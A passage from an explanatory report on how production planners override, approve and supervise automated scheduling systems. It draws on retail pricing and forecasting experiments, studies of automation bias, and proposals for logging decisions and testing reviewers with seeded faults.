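| Average effect on profit | significantly lower | 4.92% higher |
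| Product life cycle | merchants beat the tool on growing products and did worse on mature and declining ones | one of three factors examined, with profit margin and supplier size |

The experiments don't establish that people should adjust inputs and leave outputs alone. Each compared human intervention with automation, but neither randomly assigned some people to change the forecast and others to change the final order. The merchants in the two experiments were changing different things, and the retailers may or may not be the same company. The difference in profit could come from the products, the merchants or the quality of the two algorithms.

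There is still good reason to expect correcting inputs to work better than changing the output. When a merchant corrects a forecast, the algorithm works out what the correction implies for the order, a calculation she would have to do in her head if she changed the order directly. In the lorry example, the planner has the same fact whether re-solving or dragging, so that calculation accounts for the whole difference in cost. The example shows how the advantage could arise, but not how large it is in a real plant.

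The life-cycle result is probably more useful to a factory than either average. A growing product has little sales history, so a merchant who knows why customers want it can add information the tool lacks. For a mature product, the tool already has years of data. A new part on a production line is like a growing product, because its standard time may be an engineer's guess and the operator who ran the first batch has a better idea of how long it takes. After 200 batches, the recorded times deserve more weight than a hunch.

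*Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* also confirms that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily increase profit. The same is true of schedules. As noted earlier, moving B2's due date later never changes the best sequence.

A person who can change both inputs and outputs may count the same fact twice. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) consider two such linked decisions together in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*. A manager who expects a busy Saturday could raise the forecast or add people to the roster. If she does both, the shop is overstaffed. A planner who enters a slower machine speed and also moves the next job back by hand makes the same mistake.

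### Turning a hunch into a usable number

Planners tend to express what they know as a single value, such as "the lorry leaves at hour 8" or "the machine will be back by noon." A scheduling system would use this information better if it accounted for how reliable such statements usually are. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) proposes a method for this called FIND.

Flicker tests FIND on the newsvendor problem, in which a retailer must order stock before knowing demand. Ordering too much leaves unsold goods, and ordering too little loses sales. The best order depends on the whole range of likely demand and the cost of each kind of error, so a manager's best guess at demand isn't enough. FIND uses the history of forecasts to turn that guess into a probability distribution. Software can then calculate the order, which managers find difficult to do themselves.

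Across eight experiments and a broad range of conditions, FIND did better than every other ordering method that Flicker considered. In the last four, participants received their private information as images, colours or tones instead of numbers, and the method worked just as well. This matters for factories because an operator may know from a machine's sound that it is about to fail.

A plant could estimate q in the break-even rule the same way. If 9 of the last 20 urgent-transport warnings from a particular sales office were correct, the planner could start with q = 0.45. With K = 10, the re-solved override has an expected gain of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If only 2 of the 20 were correct, it has an expected loss of 1, and she should phone the haulier first. Twenty warnings give only a rough estimate, and a new haulier or a change of staff would outdate it. Flicker's orders also involved one quantity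 at a time, whereas a wrong claim about B1 affects every order behind it.

### Which overrides were worth allowing at Zalando

At the fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets the discount on each product, and category managers can override it. They cannot raise a price, and they always set the same discount for every country, although the algorithm can vary it by country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of these overrides at random and measured the effect. At the time, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

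The first experiment used only the worse half of the overrides, ranked by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The managers didn't know that the company was ignoring some of their prices. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is so large in percentage terms partly because baseline profit was small, and apparently negative for some products.

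The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of quality. For the affected products, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly overall. Blocking the half of overrides with better predictions reduced profit, so these had been helping. Blocking the other half appeared to raise profit, but this time the increase was not statistically significant.

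Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should keep the promising overrides and block the rest. A scheduling system could approximate this by calculating what each override would add to the cost. Blocking overrides automatically would be dangerous, though, because the system calculates with its own data, and local knowledge is most valuable where the system's prediction is wrong. On the system's data, the lorry override adds 2 to the cost and brings no benefit, so a filter that rejected every cost increase would always reject it.

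The filter worked better at Zalando because it could detect a common mistake in the managers' pricing, which was using the same discount in every country. Factory planners make comparable mistakes, such as adding two changeovers when one would achieve the same goal. The system can catch these by offering a cheaper schedule that still does what the planner wants. If her edit still adds cost, the system can show her the figure that its benefit must exceed, which is 2 in the lorry example.

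### What attracts a manager's attention at Zara

Zara, another fashion retailer, had the opposite problem. Its pricing tool raised clearance revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the full introduction in 2010, country managers too often ignored the tool's good recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance sales to find out why.

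The managers were supposed to maximise revenue, but they kept following an older rule of thumb based on how quickly the stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of departing from the recommended price, and each additional price to set with a 6.8% higher probability. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the recommendations slightly more often when they had more prices to set. A heavy workload can therefore make people more likely to override or more likely to accept, so managers at a plant can't assume either effect.

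Zara then displayed the revenue measure that the tool was maximising. This alone had no significant effect. When the company added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, franchise managers' adherence rose 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the two changes together also helped increase revenue.

A production planner may have an equivalent of the stock figure. If the largest number on her screen is machine utilisation, she may treat every gap in the schedule as an error and fill it at the expense of due dates. Showing her the weighted lateness would help only if she knew whether a value of 40 was good or bad for a day.

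Adherence is a sensible target at Zara because the tool had already outperformed the managers in a pilot. Without such a test, a plant could train its planners to follow a poor system. Overrides can also keep a poor system in use. Azani and colleagues describe a company whose managers kept using a badly performing forecasting system because they could overwrite its suggestions.

### When overrides help and when they harm

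An override is best justified by a specific, checkable fact that the system lacks. Psychologists call such a fact, when it is decisive, a broken-leg cue. A model may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he broke his leg yesterday should ignore that prediction. A cracked fixture or a blocked loading bay is the same kind of reason to override a schedule. Disruptions produce many such facts at once, before anyone has entered them into the system, so a planner's override is most likely to improve the schedule during a disruption. The argument is strong, but the studies above did not test it in a factory.

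Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to intervene, and the retail evidence on it conflicts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company supplied to an online retailer in China. They found that people helped most when horizons were long and uncertainty was low, and least when horizons were short and uncertainty was high.

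The two results may concern different kinds of uncertainty. A forecast for a new product is uncertain because the product has no sales history, and a manager may know something relevant. Daily sales of an old product can be uncertain because customers vary at random, and neither the manager nor the model can predict that variation. A planner should consider which kind of uncertainty she is dealing with before she intervenes.

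Reacting to random variation makes a schedule worse. If a job takes 4 hours on average and its runs vary independently, the best estimate for the next run is still 4 hours. Replacing it with the time of the last run adds that run's random error to the next one's. This doubles the variance of the forecast error, so the typical error grows by about 41%. The last run is worth using only if something has changed, such as the tool or the material. A plant that lets operators correct processing times could ask them what changed, or require several slow runs before it accepts a new standard.

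Some overrides follow such a regular pattern that local knowledge is unlikely to explain them. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock orders, shop managers constantly postponed orders when the system recommended them, or rushed to place orders when it recommended none. If they had been responding to facts about individual products, they would probably have agreed with the system more often.

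Pressure from other people can make an override more likely without making the claim behind it any truer. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that overrides can harm performance when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influence them. A sales manager who phones three times about B1 sounds more convincing than one who phones once. But if only one in ten of her urgent orders is really urgent and K is 10, qK is 1, which is below the threshold of 2. A colleague's customer who hasn't complained may have a stronger case.

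Private targets can prevent good overrides as well as cause bad ones. A supervisor whose bonus depends on few changeovers would keep A1-A2-B1-B2, which needs only one, even if he were certain about the lorry. The plant would lose K to save one changeover. Reviewing only the overrides that people made would not reveal this loss.

The size of a change is not a reliable guide to whether it helps either. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small departures from a system's advice helped, and another in which only large ones did. Planners may make a small change as a precise correction or a needless tweak, and may make a large one because of a major disruption or because they have given up on the system.

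Outside operations, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern. Across many experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat that benchmark where people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it where the AI outperformed people. The benchmark is strict, because a plant often doesn't know in advance whether the planner or the system will be better at a given decision. Still, the finding suggests that a plant should test whether a planner outperforms the system on each kind of decision before relying on her to correct it.

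### What retail results can't show

Most of the field evidence comes from retail because a large retailer makes thousands of similar decisions a day and can assign them at random. These decisions affect one another little, which limits what a factory can learn from them. A manager who discounts one coat too heavily loses money on that coat and perhaps on a few similar ones. On the four-order line, moving B1 delays A2 by eight hours. A production override often harms an order that the planner wasn't considering, so its average effect could be much worse than in retail, even if planners judge the orders they move as well as retail managers judge the products they discount.

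Category managers and production planners also have different private information. A category manager has a view about next month's fashion, while a planner may know that a pallet is missing because she has seen the empty shelf. The planner's facts are easier to verify and should be right more often, which is a reason to expect production overrides to do better than retail ones. The retail studies don't show which of these differences matters more.

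A retailer can always carry out a price override, but a production override may require a machine that is unavailable or start a job before its parts arrive. The plant then loses time even if the planner was right about the customer. Retail profits don't reflect this lost time, or the work of fetching other material and mounting other tools after each change.

The 5.8% of packages at Alibaba, the 7% of prices at Zalando and the 46.4% adherence at Zara depend on how each company counted and how good its software was, so none of them can serve as a target. A plant would have to replay past shifts with and without its own overrides to estimate their value.

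## Preventing rubber-stamping

A planner can't override a schedule well if she approves it without checking it. From outside, a careless approval looks the same as a sensible one. If she clicks "approve" after three seconds, she may have good reason to rely on the scheduling system, because faults on that line are rare and cheap to correct. She may be showing automation bias, in which case she would have approved a bad schedule just as quickly. Or she may have noticed something odd and approved anyway, because the supervisor was waiting and the plant counts late releases against her. Training in spotting faults won't help a planner who has already spotted one but is afraid to act, and a planner who is right to skip a check needs no remedy.

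Whether a planner is justified in accepting a schedule change unchecked depends on how much time a check would save. Suppose one in 500 changes is faulty, a check takes 45 seconds, and the planner's time is worth as much as the line's. If a typical fault delays the line by ten minutes, a check saves only 1.2 seconds on average even if it catches every fault, so the planner should skip it. If a typical fault delays the line by ten hours, a check that catches every fault saves 72 seconds on average and is worth making.

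People who rely too much on an automated aid can make errors of omission or commission. An error of omission means missing a fault because the system did not flag it. Suppose the stock database lists material for B1 that the warehouse scrapped yesterday. No alert appears, the planner releases A1-A2-B1-B2, and the line changes over to family B with nothing to make B1 from. An error of commission means following wrong advice. Suppose someone enters A2's due date as hour 19 instead of hour 9. The scheduling system recommends A1-B1-B2-A2, which costs only 4 on the false data. The order confirmation on the planner's desk gives the right date, but she accepts the recommendation and A2 finishes four hours late. A warning next to the "approve" button might have prevented the second error, but probably not the first, because nothing on the screen gave her a reason to check the warehouse.

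### When an aid is wrong for the first time

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained most automation bias as a problem of attention. They argued that people attend less to a process that the automation seems to handle well, and that how much less depends on the person, the situation and the system. On this account, someone who follows wrong advice has usually failed to take in the contrary evidence rather than weighed it badly.

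*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment on this in which 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause and order the right repair. One group worked without help. A second had an aid that named the cause, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and a fourth had one that carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

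The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. Participants with an aid ordered the right repair at the first attempt almost every time, compared with 91% of the time in the unaided group. The aids then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 people using them followed it. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The shares who followed the wrong diagnosis were 43%, 50% and 36% for the three aids. These did not differ significantly, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. Having to carry out the repair themselves did not clearly protect people from wrong advice.

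Participants had to click to see each reading, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. They spent as long on each reading as usual, while those who caught the error slowed down.

A second experiment, with 88 other students, used only the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked the participant what they had seen.

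| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Skipped at least one necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

Of the last five people, four could not correctly report the readings they had opened. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower one. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Lapses of attention therefore explain 10 of the 11 errors, as the 2010 account predicts. However, 11 errors is a small sample, and Manzey worked on both the account and the test.

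Half of the participants in the second experiment saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of these 44 people followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer sessions, those who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others checked 92.0%. After the early failure, participants' trust in the aid recovered slowly over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final wrong diagnosis made no significant difference.

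The experiments tested students with a few hours' practice on a space-capsule task, whereas a planner may have used the same software for three years. They may understate her complacency, because it has had longer to develop, or overstate it, because she has seen the software fail many times. The finding that people can look at information without taking it in probably carries over better, since it doesn't depend on the task. A log showing that a planner opened the order confirmation doesn't prove that she took in the date.

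### Wrong advice in production planning

Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues, in *Defective Still Deflective*, used a task closer to factory work. Twenty people read tables of stock levels and expected demand, and decided whether to order more material. In some rounds, a traffic light beside the table gave advice. The advice was always right in one version and wrong half the time in another. After every table, participants learned whether their decision had been correct.

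| | No light | Correct light | Light wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all tables | 92.6% | 95.1% | 86.5% |
| Correct decisions, 2-line tables | 95.7% | 98.4% | 90.5% |
| Correct decisions, 12-line tables | 90.0% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| Time per decision | 4.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

Participants' error rate nearly doubled, from 7.4% without a light to 13.5% with one that was wrong half the time. A light that unreliable carries no information, so they could have avoided the extra errors by ignoring it. It did the most harm on the long tables, which took the most work to check. When a product was short, participants ordered it 87% of the time without a light and 80% of the time with the defective one.

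This test is severe in that the feedback should have shown within a few tables that the light was unreliable, but mild in that each wrong decision affected only one table. *Why consider the human-in-the-loop in automated cyber-physical production systems?* (Brauner and Ziefle, 2019) found the same pattern in a later, more complex business simulation. Correct decision aids raised profit and trust, and incorrect ones lowered both. People do react to bad advice, but the falling profit suggests they don't react fast enough to avoid the harm.

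The most direct study in production scheduling is *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency* (Cegarra and Hoc, 2008), which examined how people repair schedules produced by an algorithm. It distinguishes between understanding the result and understanding the algorithm. A result is comprehensible if the schedule follows the conventions that the planner expects from the way it is displayed. Comprehensible results were necessary for good performance and for limiting complacency. Trying to make the algorithm comprehensible led to poor performance because understanding it took people too much effort.

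If that holds in other plants, planners need a schedule laid out the way they expect more than a course on solvers. For example, if jobs on the chart normally appear in order of urgency, a job that breaks this order should be marked with the reason. Most of the planners Heider and colleagues surveyed wanted detailed descriptions of the algorithms, so planners may not be asking for what helps them catch faults.

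### Why checking lapses

The usual explanation for rubber-stamping is that faults are rare, so each time a planner skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. Manzey's first experiment only partly supports this. Over time, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. That is an efficient way to check, but the danger was that some participants had stopped thinking about what they opened.

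The effort a check required had a clearer effect. Participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Most of that drop came from users of the most automated aid, who read the displays but skipped the interventions. A planner might similarly check everything on her screen but never phone the warehouse.

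*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a rational worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to verify its output. The model suggests that an arbitrarily small difference in skill can lead to quite different behaviour. For example, with the ten-hour fault from the earlier calculation, a planner who catches 65% of faults saves an average of 47 seconds per 45-second check, and so has reason to check every time. A colleague who catches 60% saves only 43 seconds and has no reason to check at all. Displays that help both planners catch slightly more faults could therefore have a large effect on how much the second one checks.

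The effect of making approval the default is harder to assess. In Manzey's first experiment, people whose aid would carry out the whole repair ordered it after 21 seconds on average, while those with the other two aids took about 28. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so people probably acted sooner because one click would quickly end the problem. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it, and people spent more time checking its diagnoses than those with a less automated aid. A plausible explanation is that they could not finish sooner by hurrying, though Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make Lorenz's result hard to interpret.

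The evidence on competing tasks is also indirect. Participants in the space-capsule experiments had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon about twice a minute. There was no comparison group without these side tasks, so the results do not show how many errors the extra load caused. The Zara data were no clearer, since a heavier workload did not affect all managers in the same way.

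Stating responsibility clearly may not prevent rubber-stamping, even though unclear responsibility seems an obvious cause. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to preselect job applicants with an AI-based dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who were told about possible errors checked more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also selected more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both. Hiring decisions also have an ethical weight that production sequences usually lack, so if a reminder of responsibility has no effect in hiring, it is unlikely to have much effect in production scheduling.

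### What each countermeasure is worth

The best-supported approach is to let planners experience real failures. In Manzey's second experiment, one early failure cut later errors from 20% to 5%, whereas in the first, 43% of people followed wrong advice despite an explicit warning. A plant can collect released schedules that turned out to be faulty, replay them on a training copy of the scheduling system, and tell each planner straight away what she missed. Five such cases might take an hour. The benefit may be narrower than the figures suggest, because the participants met a second wrong diagnosis from the same aid. A planner who has missed a false due date may learn to check due dates but still not think of a missing tool. The cases should therefore cover the kinds of fault the plant has had.

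Telling people that the system makes errors takes little effort, and Kupfer's experiment shows that it can increase checking. The warning would work better if it were specific. A planner who reads "the system does not know which fixtures are in repair" knows where to look, but will soon stop noticing a general warning such as "the system may make mistakes."

Fewer approvals leave more time for each, as the time budget for review showed, but the changes that skip approval must be ones the plant can safely leave to an audit. Keeping each approval small may also help planners resist wrong advice, for example by having them approve one line's sequence at a time instead of the whole plant's. In the experiments, the defective light lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on two-line tables and by 11 on twelve-line tables.

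If planners decide before seeing the system's proposal, it should not shape their view. Manzey's results give an idea of the possible gain, since 93% of unaided participants diagnosed the critical fault correctly, compared with only 57% of aided participants. But the aided groups did better on the 18 earlier faults. Across all 19, a person would have been right about 18.6 times with an aid and about 17.3 times without one, so a plant that gave up its aid to avoid the rare bad recommendation would make more errors overall.

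Sequencing 25 jobs by hand before looking at the proposal would take too long, but a planner can first write down the two or three orders that must not be late today, then check them against the schedule. This takes a minute, and she would have caught the wrong date for A2 if A2 was on her list. She might cling to her first idea, but most people in the experiment by Momsen and colleagues were willing to open the decision aid after choosing without it. None of these studies tested the short list itself.

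Forced reflection can mean a pause before the "approve" button works or a question that the planner has to answer. A pause seems the weaker choice. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading because they had noticed a contradiction, which a countdown doesn't create. A tick box labelled "I have checked the due dates" is no better, because most of the people in Manzey's first experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis could truthfully have ticked it. A question that requires the value itself, such as "What delivery date does the order confirmation give for A2?", would have exposed the four people who looked at the data but missed the contradiction. Answering takes perhaps 20 seconds, so a plant could ask about one important order per schedule and change the order each time. This is an inference from how the errors arose, and it needs a trial.

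The argument for rotating reviewers is that a fresh reviewer has had less time to become complacent. Manzey's second experiment doesn't support this, since people made about as many errors after five correct diagnoses as after 20, but a two-hour session can't show what happens over months. Rotation has a definite drawback in scheduling, because a replacement lacks the regular planner's local knowledge. Swapping reviewers for one day a month would preserve most of that knowledge and let a second person see what the first has stopped noticing.

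Many plants require a reason for an override but none for an approval, which makes approval quicker regardless of the schedule. Requiring a reason for both removes that difference and takes four minutes a day for eight sequences at 30 seconds each. However, planners may type "OK" or paste yesterday's sentence. A better form requires one fact that the planner confirmed outside the scheduling system and where she confirmed it, for example "B1 material on rack 14, seen at 9:20". This requirement would be unworkable for the 200 small decisions a day that the plant only audits. Kupfer's result also gives reason not to expect much from a signature alone.

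None of these measures helps the planner who sees a fault and approves the schedule anyway.

### Targets and blame

Suppose a plant rewards its planners for releasing each schedule within five minutes of a re-solve. A planner who phones the warehouse about a suspicious stock figure misses the target every time, but if she says nothing and the figure is wrong, the lost hours appear in the line's results, not hers. It is then rational for her to approve quickly, even if she is fully attentive. The plant could pause the timer whenever a planner reports a specific doubt, or measure the time only for schedules that later run without a correction.

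A target for results can instead lead planners to intervene too much. Bendul and Zahner's *The Influence of Cognitive Biases in Production Planning and Control* describes a development department at a German steel producer, with 20 machines and 35 employees, where planners had a long-term goal of delivering 95% of orders on time. When punctuality fell, they released waiting orders earlier and added safety margins to the planned lead times. This put more orders on the floor, which lengthened the queues and delayed deliveries further. The planners then felt pressed to intervene again. They knew that a change in lead times takes four weeks to affect punctuality, yet they credited their latest change whenever the figures improved. One planner doubled an order's lead time just after seeing a bad figure for the previous day.

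Bendul and Zahner attribute this to cognitive biases, which they inferred from site visits, interviews and company data. But pressure to meet the target may explain much of it without any bias. Either way, a plant that wants to stop rubber-stamping shouldn't simply demand more interventions, because planners under pressure will intervene whether or not it helps.

Blame, like targets, affects planners' choices. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to a failed automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but this person takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened. In a factory, she is usually the planner whose name is on the release. If the system gave her one minute to review 40 changes, investigators will find her approval in the log much more easily than the management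 decision that set the interval.

A planner who expects blame only for overrides will approve everything. If the plant blames her equally for approvals, she may delay releasing each schedule or ask a colleague to sign as well, which makes it even less clear who checked. After a failure, the plant should ask what she could have known and done in the time she had. If a careful colleague in her place would also have missed the fault, the plant should hold the people who designed the review responsible.

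### Paying for attention that is rarely needed

In December 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued that better AI makes human oversight more expensive, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company may respond by delaying the AI, letting it run unsupervised and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

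Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the argument in a general form. Let p be the share of schedules that contain a fault, and let e be the planner's effort, from 0 to 1. In their simplest case, she catches a fault with probability e, and the effort costs her e²/2. If the plant pays her a reward R for every schedule that turns out to be sound, she expects to gain

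R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate pR and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.8, the plant has to pay R = 0.8/p:

| Faulty schedules | Reward for each sound schedule |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 |

The effort costs her only 0.32 each time, but the reward has to be much larger because she can collect nearly all of it without checking anything. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on whether the results are correct has this problem, including spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy. With more elaborate rules, though, the minimum payment they can prove is necessary grows far more slowly. For a risk-neutral planner, it triples between the first and last rows of the table, while the simple reward rises a hundredfold.

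Some of the argument's premises fit a factory badly. One is that reviewers work only for money. Manzey's participants received a flat €70 whether or not they caught anything, and they still opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. Professional pride and the wish to follow instructions evidently motivate people too, at least for a few hours.

Another premise is that the employer can't observe effort. Software can record which documents a planner opened and for how long, so the plant could reward checking directly. But such a record is weak evidence of attention, as the people who looked without seeing show, so the premise still largely holds for attention.

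The model also assumes that a planner can't tell which schedules are likely to be faulty. In a factory she often can, because a new part, a machine just back from repair or last week's stock count makes a fault more likely. If 1 schedule in 100 is faulty overall but 1 in 10 is faulty in these cases, the simple reward needed for those schedules falls from 80 to 8. The Wharton article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look.

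Finally, the payment can't fall below zero. Suppose the plant instead fined the planner 80 for each faulty schedule she let through. With one in 100 schedules faulty, she would choose the same effort of 0.8 and expect to lose only 0.16 per schedule. In the model, punishment is a far cheaper way to get attention than reward, which may be one reason why companies resort to blame. But a real planner would worry about a rare, ruinous penalty. She could also avoid it by resigning, hiding the fault or refusing to release anything doubtful, none of which the model allows for.

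Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching errors planted by the employer. If 5% of schedules contain a planted error and each catch earns 16, the planner in their model again chooses an effort of 0.8. The bonus costs the plant 0.64 per schedule on average, however rare real faults become. For the scheme to work, the planner must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and the planted errors must never reach the shop floor. The researchers tested the idea in simulations, not with people, and planners may resent managers who try to trick them.

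A plant can apply the main point without paying a bonus. If nearly all schedules are sound, a planner will get almost no credit for careful review when she is judged by results, so the plant has to set aside time for her to do it. In the earlier example, checking the changes to urgent orders took 30% of a shift. If the staffing plan counts that time as available for other work, it will lead her to approve most changes unread.

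## Recording overrides and testing whether supervision works

Managers who set aside time for schedule review still don't know whether it catches any faults. To find out, they need a record of what reviewers decided and why, and some schedules with known faults to test the reviewers on.

### What to record about each decision

An override already carries its scope, expiry, owner and schedule version, because the scheduling system needs them for later re-solves. To judge the decision afterwards, the plant also has to know what the planner had in front of her and what happened next. The record of the lorry override could look like this:

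| Entry | Lorry example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A1-A2-B1-B2, cost 6, with a copy of the data, weights and locks behind it |
| What the planner saw | the chart and the list of changes, with B1 finishing at hour 10 |
| Time spent | 9 minutes, including a call to the haulier |
| Change | B1 must finish by hour 8; the re-solve gives A1-B1-B2-A2, cost 8 |
| Reason | missing fact: "lorry leaves at hour 8, haulier confirmed by phone" |
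| Expiry | when the lorry leaves |
| Outcome | lorry left at hour 8 with B1 on board; A2 four hours late |

The copy of the data is easy to leave out, but it is hard to recreate later. Someone may correct a due date in the database within a week, and then nobody can tell what the planner could have known. The software can fill in most of the other entries, including the finish times, but a person has to record whether the reason turned out to be true, because B1 finishing on time doesn't prove that there was a lorry.

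Approvals need to be recorded as well as overrides, because a log of overrides alone does not show faults that a planner let through. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log overrides with their reasons and to record the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions.

Review time is useful mainly for showing that changes weren't checked. Three seconds is too short to check 40 changes, but a planner could spend nine minutes on them without checking them either. Making planners type in more figures won't fix this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, describes keeping a log as a classic way to hold an operator's attention, but notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

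A short list works better than an empty text box for recording the reason for an override. The options are wrong data, a missing constraint, a changed priority, or an instruction the crew can't carry out, each with one sentence of detail. Each option should point to somebody who can fix the cause. If planners choose "other" half the time, the list doesn't match their actual reasons.

### What the override rate can't show

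Suppose three teams each review 400 schedules, of which 20 are faulty, and each team changes 44.

| Team | Faulty schedules changed | Sound schedules changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 of 20 | 26 of 380 | 11% |
| Mediocre | 6 of 20 | 38 of 380 | 11% |
| Choosing at random | about 2 of 20 | about 42 of 380 | 11% |

A manager can't tell these teams apart from the override rate alone. Setting a target for the rate would make things worse, because the easiest way for a team to reach 11% is to change schedules at random.

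A very high override rate isn't a reliable sign of good supervision either. Bainbridge describes an automated plant where night-shift operators turned the automation off and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. She connects this with how much skill matters to the people who have it. Someone who saw only the log might have concluded that the automation failed every night.

The override rate is still worth plotting, since a sudden change needs an explanation. If it falls from 11% to 4% in the month after a software update, either the schedules have improved or the planners have given up correcting them. Splitting the rate by line and by reason often helps show which. But the plant can't tell which of the three teams it has unless it knows which schedules were faulty.

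### Seeded faults in a test copy

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. A checklist covers items such as whether overseers have had training or whether a stop button exists. It is quick to complete, but a plant can pass even if its planners catch no errors. An empirical test measures whether people detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. It takes time and expertise, its results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat it, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two. In scheduling, a checklist can cover whether locks survive a re-solve, but finding out what planners notice requires a test.

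A seeded fault is a known error that the plant places in a test schedule to see whether reviewers find it. An engineer might take a past schedule, change A2's due date from hour 9 to hour 19 and re-solve, so that the schedule fits the false date as it would after a real typing error. The order confirmation keeps the true date. Reviewers get this schedule among many unaltered ones, with their usual time limit and documents, and a colleague answers their phone calls as the warehouse. The plant should record whether they changed the schedule and whether the change dealt with the planted error.

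The faults used to test supervision should be ones that a person could find. Bainbridge argues that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. A schedule that relies on a fixture in repair, a scrapped batch of material or a false delivery date is therefore a fair test, but one that merely costs 2% more than the best schedule would be pointless.

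Airports have long used this method. *Threat image projection* superimposes stored pictures of weapons on the X-ray images of real bags. It can run during normal work because missing a weapon that isn't in the bag does no harm. But if a planner missed a false due date in a live schedule, the wrong job could go to a machine. Seeded schedules should therefore be kept in a test copy of the scheduling system, with its own logins and no connection to the shop floor. Before each session, someone should try to release a schedule from the test copy and confirm that nothing reaches the shop floor.

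The main weakness is that the faults are artificial. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of images that represent what screeners have to detect, and accounting for how difficult each image is. A plant that builds its fault library from the override log will collect only faults its planners already catch. Late orders, scrapped batches and stoppages are a better source if engineers trace them back to an approved schedule.

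Seeded faults are also more frequent than real ones. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. A test with a fault in every fourth schedule will therefore overstate how well reviewers detect faults on an ordinary day, when perhaps one schedule in 100 is faulty.

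Planners may also come to distrust the scheduling system. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failure for this reason. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A test copy avoids most of this problem if the plant tells planners after each session which errors it planted.

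### Replaying past overrides

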